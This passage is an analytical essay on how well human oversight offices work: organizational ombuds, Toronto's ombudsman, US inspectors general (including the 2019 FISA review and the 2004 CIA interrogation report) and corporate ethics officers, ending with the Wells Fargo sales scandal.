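Most available figures on organizational ombuds come from the IOA, which surveys its practicing members every two years. For the 2020 survey, Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider asked ombuds to consider their five most serious cases and mark every way information had reached the right person (*Thinking about the Most Serious Cases Reported by Organizational Ombuds*, 2020).

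| How the information got there | Ombuds reporting this for at least one case |
|---|---|
| Ombuds passed it on with permission, without identifying the source | Nearly four-fifths |
| Visitor acted directly, with the ombuds's help | Almost three-quarters |
| Ombuds passed it on with permission, identifying the source | Nearly two-thirds |
| Some other route not listed in the survey | Nearly half |
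| Compliance office found it for itself | About a quarter |
| Ombuds broke confidentiality | 6 percent |

These are shares of ombuds, not of cases. If 100 ombuds each described five cases, and six of the ombuds broke confidentiality in one case each, the rate would be six in 500 cases, or 1.2 percent. Nearly two-fifths of the ombuds had first heard of at least one of their cases from a senior officer, so senior staff use the office too.

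The 2024 survey covered work in 2023, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Publishes Summary of 2024 Practice Survey* (2024). MIT Sloan's *The most serious cases reported by organizational ombuds* reports that more than 74 percent of ombuds had handled a serious case involving a decision by a leader, manager or supervisor, and about 48 percent had heard an allegation of retaliation in such a case. Three-quarters had received permission to pass on information without naming its source, close to the 2020 figure. MIT Sloan does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, so it is hard to know how well these percentages represent the profession.

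There is also no agreed definition of a serious case. In *Assessing—and Possibly Keeping Data or Private Notes about—the Most Serious Cases*, Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues (2026) invite each ombuds to define the term to suit the employer. They also recommend tracking serious cases because these cases help show the value of having an ombuds. That is a sensible way to defend a budget, but it gives ombuds a reason to remember their cases as serious and their own part in them as important.

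The surveys are still decent evidence that serious concerns reach these offices and that anonymous routes to managers exist, because an ombuds knows whether he passed on a warning and whether the visitor agreed. But the surveys cannot show what managers would have done without the warning, and the ombuds often does not know what managers did after receiving it.

Rowe (2026) writes in *The Rationale for a “Whenever an Outcome” Checklist for Ombuds* that there are "almost no metrics" for the outcomes of ombuds work. Results can take years to appear, and managers or the visitors themselves usually fix the problem. Visitors may never report back, and if they do, the ombuds needs permission to repeat the story. She proposes a checklist of achievements that the ombuds ticks off as they happen, including a "high probability of having helped to save a life". She describes the ticks as self-reports,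 not scientific measurement.

She recommends keeping the list as ticks in random squares on graph paper, with no dates, so that an ombuds questioned about them cannot remember when he made them. Where several ombuds share an office, she says they should use identical pads with typed headings, so that nobody's handwriting is on them. These precautions make sense when a court may order an ombuds to hand over notes, but they also prevent a researcher from matching a tick to a decision and checking whether the warning came first.

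Some evidence of an ombuds office's effectiveness could be collected without identifying anyone. When Rowe started at MIT, the university's leaders promised not to ask who came to see her but wanted totals, as she recalls in *Using Operationally Useful Data to Communicate Ombuds Value and Effectiveness* (2026). She has also stressed measuring conditions before an ombuds office opens. An employer could then compare lawsuits or resignations before and after, preferably against similar workplaces without an ombuds. But a fall in lawsuits might also mean that the office had talked people out of good claims. The IOA's *Research Hub* lists evidence of effectiveness among its research goals, but its entry for research on the subject is marked as coming soon.

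### How publication creates pressure

A classical ombudsman cannot order officials to follow a recommendation. His influence comes from the published report, which gives legislators and journalists an independent account of what went wrong and what officials should do about it. Officials who refuse a recommendation may have to defend their refusal to the people who control their budget.

Toronto's ombudsman office opened in April 2009 to oversee a city administration of about 50,000 people. It handled 1,827 complaints in 2013 and settled most of them informally. Only a few complaints in every thousand led to a formal investigation, which could take more than a year. Officials could correct facts and discuss the recommendations and deadlines before publication.

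*The Impact of Ombudsman Investigations on Public Administration* (Siemiatycki, Noack and colleagues, 2015) describes how city officials felt this pressure. One manager said that "the goal is to not be in the report". Others complained about sensational titles and language that seemed written for the media. Their irritation suggests that the publicity put pressure on them, since they would not have minded a report that nobody read.

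That pressure also makes compliance rates hard to interpret. One senior executive guessed that the city had disagreed with about one recommendation in a hundred. But a manager said it was politically very difficult to reject any, even if staff thought a fifth would not work. Officials would announce that they agreed and give a timetable. Toronto's compliance rate was close to perfect if compliance means agreeing to a recommendation. A stricter definition would require officials to have carried out the change, and an even stricter one would require better treatment for residents, which someone would have to check separately.

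### What Toronto officials said had changed

Siemiatycki and colleagues at Ryerson University randomly chose eight of the city organizations involved in the 18 investigations that the office had published by August 2013, and invited 48 senior officials to interviews. Thirty-three (69 percent) took part. A large majority described the office's effects as positive, and only a few thought it had little effect or a harmful one. Twenty-eight of the officials rated its influence in 13 areas on a scale of zero to five. Ratings were highest for customer service, communication with the public, and procedures, and lowest for legislation.

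The ombudsman commissioned the study and helped pay for it, and the City Manager encouraged staff to take part. The researchers kept participants' names from the ombudsman, which should have made it easier to be candid. She had also criticized these officials, so their praise is stronger evidence than praise from her own staff would be. But they were describing their impressions, which the researchers acknowledge were not always supported by official records. Participation was lowest among directors and managers, who had to carry out the recommendations.

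The examples are more persuasive than the ratings. In one case, city staff cut down a tree in the garden of a resident with dementia and failed to deal with her properly. After the ombudsman's 2010 report, the city adopted a new policy for serving people with cognitive disabilities or mental illness. At least ten interviewees cited this case as an important improvement, and many used the report's phrase "diminished capacity". The study connects a particular report to a particular change, though it does not trace how the policy was written.

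In another investigation, the ombudsman examined how the city had helped residents after a fire in a city-owned apartment building and found responsibilities scattered across departments. The city then brought those responsibilities together. A senior executive recalled that there had been "fiefdoms" and that the report gave officials "solid footing" to change them. Some managers apparently already wanted this reorganization but could not get it through on their own, so without the report it might have happened later or not at all.

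In another case, a division head said that staff had found the problem and carried out every recommendation before the report appeared, and that the report did not really acknowledge this. If so, the report changed nothing there, although the prospect of an investigation may have led the staff to act sooner.

Publication also had drawbacks. One senior executive had seen staff traumatized after investigations, and some leave their city jobs, even though the reports did not name staff. A senior executive also said that the ombudsman, the auditor general and the city's other watchdogs had together made employees afraid to take risks.

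Even so, officials increasingly asked the ombudsman for private advice before anyone complained. One division head said most of his contact with the office was for such advice. An organizational ombuds also gives private advice, but a Toronto manager who ignored the ombudsman's advice knew that the same office could later investigate him and publish the result.

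## Power to investigate and publish: inspectors general

US inspectors general can publish criticism of officials, as Toronto's ombudsman does, and have a legal right to the government records they need to support it. They cannot make an agency act on what they find.

### Legal powers

Before 1978, auditors and investigators in federal agencies could work for the managers whose programs they examined. A Senate committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest". The Inspector General Act of 1978 put audits and investigations at 12 agencies under separate inspectors general. Congress has substantially amended the Act four times since, mainly to create more inspector general offices and strengthen their independence, according to the Congressional Research Service.

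Whoever appoints an inspector general must disregard party politics and choose someone with proven ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigations. Nearly all inspectors general serve indefinite terms. In most cases Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before one is removed, but this did not stop President Trump from dismissing inspectors general in 2020 and 2025. A federal judge ruled some of those dismissals unlawful.

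Agency heads generally cannot block an audit or investigation, although the law makes some exceptions for national security. Inspectors general can open an investigation on their own initiative, hire their own staff, take confidential complaints from employees and question witnesses under oath. They can subpoena documents, but most cannot compel people outside the government to testify. The Inspector General Act also requires them to promptly report suspected federal crimes to the Attorney General, according to the text published by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG).

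Inspectors general have a right to agency records, but it is hard to enforce if the agency refuses to cooperate. Two of them have publicized obstruction that they could not end. In May 2025, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education complained to Congress of "unreasonable denials and repeated delays". In 2026, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the department had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases, and that one refusal was holding up a criminal investigation.

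The Act also makes it harder to underfund an office unnoticed. For most inspectors general, the President's budget must show Congress how much the office originally requested and include any warning from the inspector general that a lower figure would "substantially inhibit" the work.

### Reporting to two masters

Inspectors general must keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about serious problems and progress in fixing them. Their twice-yearly reports go first to the agency head, who has 30 days to forward them to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. The reports must be available to the public within 60 days.

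The seven-day letter is for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, and the prospect of one may persuade some agency heads to fix a problem before one is sent. Most inspectors general must also post each audit or inspection report online within three days of giving the agency the final version.

Answering to both the agency and Congress also creates a conflict, because the office needs the agency's cooperation to do its work but must also assure Congress that it is not too friendly with the agency. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act foresaw this conflict and thought the advantages of the arrangement far outweighed the risks. But members of Congress may not want to embarrass a President of their own party.

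A military commander's inspector general, by contrast, works for that commander alone. Under Army Regulation 20-1, an Army inspector general belongs to the commander's personal staff, as a chaplain does, and serves as the commander's "eyes, ears, voice, and conscience". The commander decides whether to order an investigation, receives the report and chooses what to do about it.

That arrangement suits a commander who wants to find out about an abusive sergeant or unsafe barracks, and he may take private criticism better than a public report. It works badly when the commander himself is at fault, so the Army sends allegations against generals to its headquarters inspector general. But an allegation against a colonel may still go to an inspector who reports directly to that colonel.

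### From an allegation to follow-up

In the fall of 2023, news articles described a toxic and sexualized workplace at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The agency's inspector general formed a team of auditors, investigators and lawyers. The mix made sense because auditors usually examine how a program or organization works, while investigators examine individuals' conduct, and the allegations concerned both.

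The team published its findings in two parts. CIGIE, the council to which all the statutory inspectors general belong, summarizes them in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress*. The first part contains six recommendations about the workplace, including better protection for employees who feared retaliation. The second covers five senior officials. The team found that some had behaved inappropriately and that some of their actions had failed to protect victims of harassment.

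The inspector general could not dismiss the officials or order the FDIC to adopt the recommendations. An agency may agree or disagree with all or part of each recommendation. If it agrees, the recommendation stays open and the inspector general keeps reporting it to Congress until the agency carries it out.

None of the five officials still works at the FDIC. CIGIE counts this as accountability, but does not say why each of them left or whether the FDIC has carried out all six recommendations. Pressure on the FDIC also came from outside the inspector general's office. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb had published a damning review for the FDIC's board in May 2024, and the agency's chairman announced later that month that he would step down.

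Most complaints to inspectors general do not lead to an investigation. In the year to September 2025, their hotlines processed 825,027 complaints and their offices closed 15,916 investigations, about one for every 52 complaints. The two figures do not cover the same cases, but the gap shows how much depends on the staff who decide which complaints to pursue.

### What the totals count

CIGIE's February 2026 report gives government-wide results for that year, almost all of which required a decision by someone outside the inspector general's office.

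| Result, year to September 2025 | Number | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, inspection and evaluation reports | 1,999 | Inspectors general |
| Successful criminal prosecutions | 3,957 | Prosecutors and courts |
| Successful civil actions | 1,332 | Government lawyers, courts or agencies |
| Suspensions and bans from government business | 3,804 | Agencies |
| Reprimands, demotions, dismissals and similar actions | 3,091 | Employers |

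Prosecutions rose from 3,675 the year before and civil actions from 1,015, while the number of reports fell slightly from 2,042, according to *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025). Prosecutions often result from investigations that began years earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well the offices are working now. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis that found some offices produced dramatically fewer reports in the six months after September 2025.

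In its annual report, CIGIE gives a total of $65.6 billion in "potential savings". The combined budget of the offices, excluding those in the intelligence agencies, was about $3.9 billion, so CIGIE claims a return of about $17 for every dollar. It does not say how many recommendations the offices made or how many remain open, although its website, Oversight.gov, has a searchable database of open recommendations.

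About $45 billion of this consists of recommendations. Inspectors general recommended that agencies put $22.9 billion to better use, for example by canceling unnecessary spending, and questioned another $22.1 billion in costs. A questioned cost may be legitimate. Under the statute on GovInfo, auditors can question a cost as unsupported just because its paperwork is inadequate. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found $548 million in unsupported costs in one program for farm and food workers, but this does not mean that the money was stolen or wasted.

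Suppose auditors question $10 million in grants because the receipts are missing. The agency finds receipts for $6 million, decides to reclaim the other $4 million and collects $1 million. The potential savings would still be counted as $10 million.

The other $20.6 billion comes from investigations and is closer to money actually collected. It includes voluntary repayments, but also court-ordered fines and restitution that defendants may never pay. If we count only this part, the return falls to about $5.30 per dollar. Even that overstates the return, because the $3.9 billion cost figure excludes the prosecutors and other agencies that worked on the same cases.

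The totals also vary widely from year to year. Recommendations to put funds to better use were worth $74.6 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and $26.4 billion in 2024. A few very large recommendations probably explain more of that fall than any change in the quality of the work. The totals leave out reports that protect people's rights without saving money, even when those reports lead to major changes.

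### The 2019 review of surveillance applications

The Justice Department inspector general's review of FBI surveillance applications was a report of that kind. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the FBI ask a special court for permission to monitor suspected agents of foreign powers. The target does not know about the application and cannot dispute it, so the judge depends on the FBI to disclose evidence on both sides.

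In October 2016, a court gave the FBI permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court renewed the permission three times, allowing about 11 months of surveillance in total. The FBI's applications relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia.

DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and interviews with more than 100 witnesses. Two people outside the department refused interviews, and the inspector general could not compel them to testify. The review concluded that the FBI had adequate grounds to open its wider investigation into the Trump campaign, and it found no evidence that political bias had influenced that decision. But it also identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions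 in the applications to monitor Carter Page.

| Subject | Seven errors in the first application | Ten more in the renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Omitted his past role as an approved contact of another US agency; omitted his statement that he had never met the campaign's manager, Paul Manafort; used his incriminating remarks but left out his denials | Omitted his role with the other agency again, despite a reminder; omitted evidence that he had no part in changing the Republican platform on Ukraine |
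| Steele | Overstated how far others had confirmed his past work; claimed without support that he had not given information directly to Yahoo News | Omitted professional contacts' criticism of his judgment; omitted a Justice Department official's information about his motives and clients; did not update the account of who was behind his research; did not correct the Yahoo News claim; omitted an internal finding that his past reporting on crime was "minimally corroborated" |
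| Steele's sources | Omitted Steele's description of an important source as a "boaster" | Omitted contradictions between Steele's reports and his main source's account |
| Other people | Omitted campaign adviser George Papadopoulos's denial that the campaign was working with Russia | Omitted his later denial of involvement in the hacking of Democratic emails; omitted a professor's denial that he had told Papadopoulos of a Russian offer to help |

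The omission of Page's work with the other agency led to a criminal case. In June 2017, an FBI agent wanted a definite answer about Page's history with that agency before signing the last renewal. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the agency by adding that Page was "not a source", and the agent relied on it. The inspector general discovered the change and told the Attorney General and the FBI director. In August 2020, Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

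The inspector general published the review on 9 December 2019. Eight days later, the surveillance court ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate. The Justice Department's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* states that the inspector general's findings prompted the order. In January 2020 the department conceded that the last two applications lacked enough evidence to justify surveillance. In March the court barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from preparing new applications.

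The FBI changed its procedures too. In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Inspector General Michael Horowitz (2019) recommended forms that would require agents to disclose evidence against their case. He also wanted agents to recheck facts carried over from earlier applications and to get written approval from an informant's handling agent for any description of that informant. FBI Director Christopher Wray ordered more than 40 corrective steps, including new forms along these lines.

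On the day he published the review, Horowitz also opened an audit of other applications. By March 2020 his staff had found problems in all 29 they sampled, according to Gordon (2020). Supporting files were missing for four, and the other 25 contained errors or inadequately supported facts. According to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*, the FBI accepted the findings and said the steps Wray had already ordered should fix the problems.

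A missing file or an unsupported detail did not necessarily mislead a judge. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications* reports that 30 later accuracy reviews by the Justice Department found material problems (ones that could affect the court's decision) in two applications. Because the applications dated from 2019, the reviews show little about whether the new procedures worked.

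This is still a strong, well-documented case of an inspector general having an effect. In July 2018, the Justice Department wrote to the court defending the Page applications. It did not know about the contradictions between Steele and his main source until the inspector general pointed them out. Eighteen months after that letter, it disowned two of the four applications. The changes came too late for Page, whose surveillance had ended more than two years before the review appeared.

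### The 2004 report on CIA interrogations

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began examining the agency's secret detention program in early 2003. The head of the clandestine service had told him about a prisoner's death and allegations of unauthorized interrogation methods, and some CIA employees had raised concerns about possible human rights violations. Helgerson finished his classified report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, in May 2004. It described interrogators threatening a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. They had also used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, 183 times on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. The interrogators had used far more water than Justice Department lawyers had described when they approved the technique.

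Some of the important changes came before the report, so it cannot have caused them. CIA Director George Tenet signed the first formal rules on interrogation and confinement in January 2003, after the prisoner's death. The CIA waterboarded a prisoner for the last time that March, 14 months before Helgerson finished the report. His inquiry may still have made interrogators more cautious.

The report is much more likely to have influenced what happened next. On 27 May 2004, Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department office that gives the government legal advice, wrote to the CIA about the report. He was concerned that interrogators had not kept to the limits his office had assumed, and advised against any waterboarding until lawyers had reviewed the matter. On 4 June, Tenet suspended all the program's coercive techniques. But photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu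 Ghraib in Iraq had caused a worldwide scandal weeks earlier, and the CIA wanted political as well as legal backing before going on. Helgerson's findings gave officials a specific legal reason to stop, though the scandal probably made them more willing to listen.

CIA interrogators were using coercive techniques again by August 2004, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 study of the program. In May 2005, Justice Department lawyers cited Helgerson's report when they reapproved the techniques, including waterboarding, with tighter limits and more medical supervision. The report thus helped the CIA strengthen the program's legal basis. President Obama ended the program in January 2009.

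Helgerson also had no practical way to appeal to the public. The CIA's inspector general works under a separate law that does not require the office to post its reports. Congressional intelligence leaders received his report in 2004, but the public could not read a substantial version until August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued and the program had ended. The Justice Department inspector general's findings, by contrast, were public when the surveillance court acted on them.

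### Catching problems after the event

Critics complain that inspectors general spend too much time counting waste and checking compliance. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, on the difference between counting people who attend a job training program and finding out how many "get and keep a job". The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that the figures Congress requires encourage this habit. It also points out that when inspectors general review each other's offices, they check whether the work met professional standards, not whether it improved anything. Some audits do look at results. In 2018, the Department of Labor's inspector general found that Job Corps, a training program for young people, could not show that it helped participants find meaningful jobs related to their training.

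A more serious objection is that inspectors usually investigate after the damage is done. Defenders reply that officials behave better when they expect someone to check. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, which the economist Benjamin Olken described in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would definitely examine their project, while the usual chance was about 4 percent. The share of spending that engineers could not account for was eight percentage points lower in those villages than in the others. Project officials' relatives also got more of the jobs, so officials may have partly switched to favoritism that auditors were less likely to object to.

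The surveillance case is evidence on the other side. Members of the FBI team told Horowitz's staff that they had expected close scrutiny of the Page applications, yet three hand-picked teams made basic errors. Many team members said they had not seen why the information left out mattered. Fear of an audit can deter an official who knows he is overcharging for gravel, but it does much less to correct someone who believes he has the right suspect. Questions asked before the first application was filed did make a small difference. Stuart Evans, a Justice Department lawyer, kept asking about Steele's possible political bias, and his colleagues added a footnote about it, but he could not ask about evidence the FBI had not shown him.

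Inspectors general sometimes act early. In February 2025, less than three weeks after the Trump administration froze foreign aid, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development warned that the freeze and staff cuts had weakened safeguards on $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds. Recent administrations have also involved inspectors general in designing defenses against fraud. The Congressional Research Service warns that inspectors general may later have to audit, and perhaps criticize, systems they helped design. An ombuds avoids drafting policy for much the same reason.

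## Legal incentives and a line to the board: corporate ethics officers

A company can generally dismiss its ethics officer when it likes, and the officer, unlike an inspector general, has no right to publish findings. But US law gives the company a financial reason to employ one. A company that commits a federal crime may pay a much smaller fine, or avoid charges altogether, if it had a serious program for preventing and detecting crime.

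### How sentencing law created the job

Under federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. A few companies, mainly defense contractors, set up ethics offices in the 1980s, but most large companies had little legal reason to do so until November 1991, when the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organizations took effect. The Commission, which advises federal judges on punishment, describes the approach as "carrot and stick" in its review of the first 30 years (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2022).

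The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) contains the current rules. An effective program needs written standards, training, monitoring, discipline and a way for employees to report crimes without fear of retaliation. The board must oversee the program, and a senior executive must have overall responsibility for it. Whoever runs it from day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. A program can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime for which the company is being sentenced.

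### What a program is worth in court

A judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5. A company with at least 5,000 employees gets 5 more points if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Obstructing justice adds 3. An effective program takes off 3, and cooperating fully and accepting responsibility takes off 2. If the company also reported the crime promptly, before an investigation was imminent, it gets 5 points off instead of 2.

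Suppose sales staff at a company with 6,000 employees defraud customers. The company gains $20 million, the largest of the three amounts, and repays the customers separately. It has no record of similar offenses.

| What happened | Culpability score | Base fine multiplied by | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only junior staff took part; company cooperated but had no effective program | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $12 million to $24 million |
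| The same, with an effective program | 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1 million to $4 million |
| A senior executive took part; company reported the crime, but its ethics officer had no direct line to the board | 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 | 1 to 2 | $20 million to $40 million |
| The same, with a direct line to the board | 5 + 5 − 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $8 million to $16 million |

The last two rows differ because a company normally loses credit for its program when a senior executive is involved in the crime. It keeps the credit only if it meets four conditions. The program must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company must have reported it promptly, and nobody running the program can have been involved. The person running the program must have "direct reporting obligations" to the board or a board committee. In this example, that last condition is worth at least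 $12 million.

To meet the condition, the officer needs express authority to speak to directors in person, promptly about any possible crime and at least once a year about the program. The directors do not have to appoint the officer, set the officer's pay or approve the officer's dismissal. The rule therefore rewards access to the board but not independence from management, and an officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive can satisfy it.

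Courts rarely give organizations credit for a compliance program. Watnik (2023), citing the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 30-year review, reports that 10.4 percent of convicted organizations had a compliance and ethics program, but only 11 organizations, or 0.5 percent, received a lower culpability score for it. The Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that judges sentenced 110 organizations in the 2025 fiscal year and applied these fine rules to 36. One of the 36 had an effective program. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that none of them earned the reduction for reporting its own crime.

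These figures do not show that programs fail. Two-thirds of the 110 organizations had fewer than 50 employees, so many were probably too small to have an ethics officer. The figures also cover only convictions, so they leave out companies that prosecutors chose not to charge because of their programs. For a large company, avoiding charges is the more valuable reward.

### What prosecutors look for

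Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it and what settlement to accept. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to assess the program both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision. A company can therefore benefit from improving its program after it is caught, whereas the sentencing credit depends on the program in place at the time of the crime.

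The guidance has three main questions: whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to work, and whether it works in practice. On authority, prosecutors ask how senior the compliance staff are compared with other executives, who decides their pay and dismissal, and whether the company has refused their requests for money. They also ask whether compliance staff report directly to the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers sit in on those meetings. The 2024 update added questions about how a company manages the risks of the AI it uses.

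Prosecutors may also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of a compliance concern. That is close to asking for documented effect on decisions, and prosecutors can get an answer more easily than most researchers because they can obtain the company's emails. A record of such cases helps the company, but a record of objections that managers ignored could damage it, so some managers may prefer that the ethics officer not write those down.

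In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a single policy on corporate crime for all its prosecutors. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less. If they also cooperate fully, the department will not make them accept an outside monitor. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* adds that companies must still find the root cause of the misconduct and run an effective compliance program. The policy gives an ethics officer who has found a crime a strong argument for telling the government quickly.

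His argument is weaker if the company does not expect to be caught. In the example above, an effective program cuts the minimum fine for a crime by junior staff by $11 million. If the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance of conviction, the expected saving is $550,000. At 1 percent it is $110,000, which might not pay for one compliance officer. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* notes that the department still used the 2024 criteria in spring 2026, but its title suggests that prosecutors were bringing fewer cases. Companies may still want to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity and prosecution under a later administration.

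### Where the officer should report

Most of the argument about reporting lines concerns three choices: the general counsel, the chief executive and a committee of the board.

Reporting to the general counsel gives the ethics officer easy access to legal advice and to someone the chief executive listens to. A company can also investigate more frankly when its lawyers direct the work, because attorney-client privilege may keep communications with them out of court. But the general counsel's job is to defend the company. If the ethics officer wants to warn customers about a fault and the general counsel wants to avoid admitting liability, the general counsel can overrule the ethics officer before anyone else hears the argument. In 2023 guidance for healthcare companies, the US health department's inspector general advised that compliance officers should not report to the legal or finance department.

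An officer who reports to the chief executive has more status and is more likely to hear about a decision before it is final. This works well if the chief executive wants to know about problems in the divisions, but badly if the chief executive approved the conduct in question or is close to the manager responsible.

A board committee can protect the officer from both of them, especially if it controls his pay and dismissal. But directors are part-time and rely heavily on what managers tell them. They may not meet until after a product has gone on sale. If the officer goes to them over the chief executive's head, colleagues may stop telling him things.

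Many companies compromise by giving the ethics officer a solid reporting line to an executive and a dotted line to someone else. The executive usually sets the officer's pay and writes the appraisal, while the other person has a right to information. When the two disagree, the officer has an obvious reason to side with the executive.

### Whether programs are more than window dressing

*Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), by Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran, tested whether companies set up ethics programs for show. It combined company records with a survey of large US corporations, about a quarter of which replied. An ethics program is decoupled when the company keeps its formal structure but the program doesn't affect ordinary decisions. A code of conduct is easy to decouple because managers can sign it and forget it, while ethics is harder to ignore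 when it is part of a manager's appraisal.

Outside pressure was associated with the kinds of ethics program that are easy to keep separate from everyday work. Commitment from top management was associated with those programs too, but also with programs that were part of everyday work. This suggests that the sentencing guidelines could get a company to create an ethics office without getting it to listen to the office. The study cannot establish cause, because executives' concern for ethics may lead to serious programs or result from them. Survey respondents were also often describing programs they ran themselves.

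In *Legitimating the Legitimate* (2014), Treviño and three colleagues interviewed ethics and compliance officers about how they gained standing. The law had given companies a reason to create the job, but officers had to earn their coworkers' acceptance through daily work with managers. The interviews help explain why two officers with the same title and reporting line can have very different influence, but they do not measure how often officers changed decisions.

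The largest study of hotlines is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They used records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for many companies, to compare employees' use of the hotlines with the companies' later lawsuits and fines. Early results, released in 2018, drew on more than 1.2 million reports from over 900 public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports, a fairly large difference, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years.

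The result is useful because managers might otherwise take a busy hotline as a sign of a company in trouble. Reports may let companies fix problems before they reach court. Or employees may report more at well-run companies, which would have faced fewer lawsuits anyway. The researchers could not fully adjust for how honest a company's managers were. As with ombuds offices, fewer lawsuits do not necessarily mean that fewer people were harmed.

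### What Wells Fargo's own staff knew

The American bank Wells Fargo had a hotline, an investigations team, auditors and thousands of risk staff while its branch employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Many did it to meet sales goals, which managers enforced with rankings and the threat of dismissal. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

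Wells Fargo staff identified the cause at least 12 years before the bank acted on it. In August 2004, a manager in the Internal Investigations group reported that cases of employees cheating on sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that employees "feel they cannot make sales goals without gaming the system". The manager cited two other banks that had greatly reduced dismissals by changing their sales incentives, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss employees who missed them.

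The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The directors found no evidence that anyone took it higher. In December a task force sent Carrie Tolstedt a memo about its work that left out the investigator's findings. Tolstedt ran regional banking at the time and later ran the whole division.

The investigators were fairly independent of the people they investigated. They reported to the audit department until 2012, then to human resources and, from September 2014, to the central risk department. The directors found no sign that managers in the branch division had pressured investigators to drop cases or could overrule their findings. But an investigation normally ended with a decision about one employee. If the investigators established that a banker had forged a signature, the bank would dismiss him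 but keep the sales goal that had pushed him to do it.

The hotline, EthicsLine, also worked in the limited sense that people used it. Allegations of sales misconduct from all sources rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Relative to the number of employees, they nearly tripled. In July 2012, the head of corporate security, Michael Bacon, warned senior auditors about an increase in EthicsLine reports and a "spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". The auditors did not follow up, and one said he had assumed Bacon was doing so.

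The rise in reports at Wells Fargo complicates Stubben and Welch's finding. Hotline calls can increase because employees trust the hotline or because there is more to report, and sales pressure at the bank was probably producing more misconduct. Whatever the cause, the calls could do little to prevent further abuses while managers treated each one as a separate case.

Some of this information reached the board's audit committee long before the scandal. The committee's papers had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, and later ones included EthicsLine figures. But this material appeared in quarterly packages alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and money laundering, and the summaries at the front almost never mentioned it. Directors would have had to put the figures together themselves to see the pattern.

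Risk staff were closer to the problem and had a worse reporting line. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported directly to Tolstedt, with a secondary reporting line to the central risk department. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could raise concerns but could not order the division to change. In 2012, a senior West Coast manager, Lisa Stevens, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. He questioned the division about them and was very dissatisfied with its presentation in reply. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line".

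The auditors had more independence but failed to examine why employees were cheating, and did not interview branch bankers about it. In 2013 they rated the system for detecting sales violations "Effective" because it found employees who cheated and the bank dismissed them. They also rated the division's culture "Strong" that year and the next. The report has chapters on the legal, risk, audit, investigations and human resources departments, but none on the bank's ethics office, Global Ethics and Integrity, which suggests that the office played little part.

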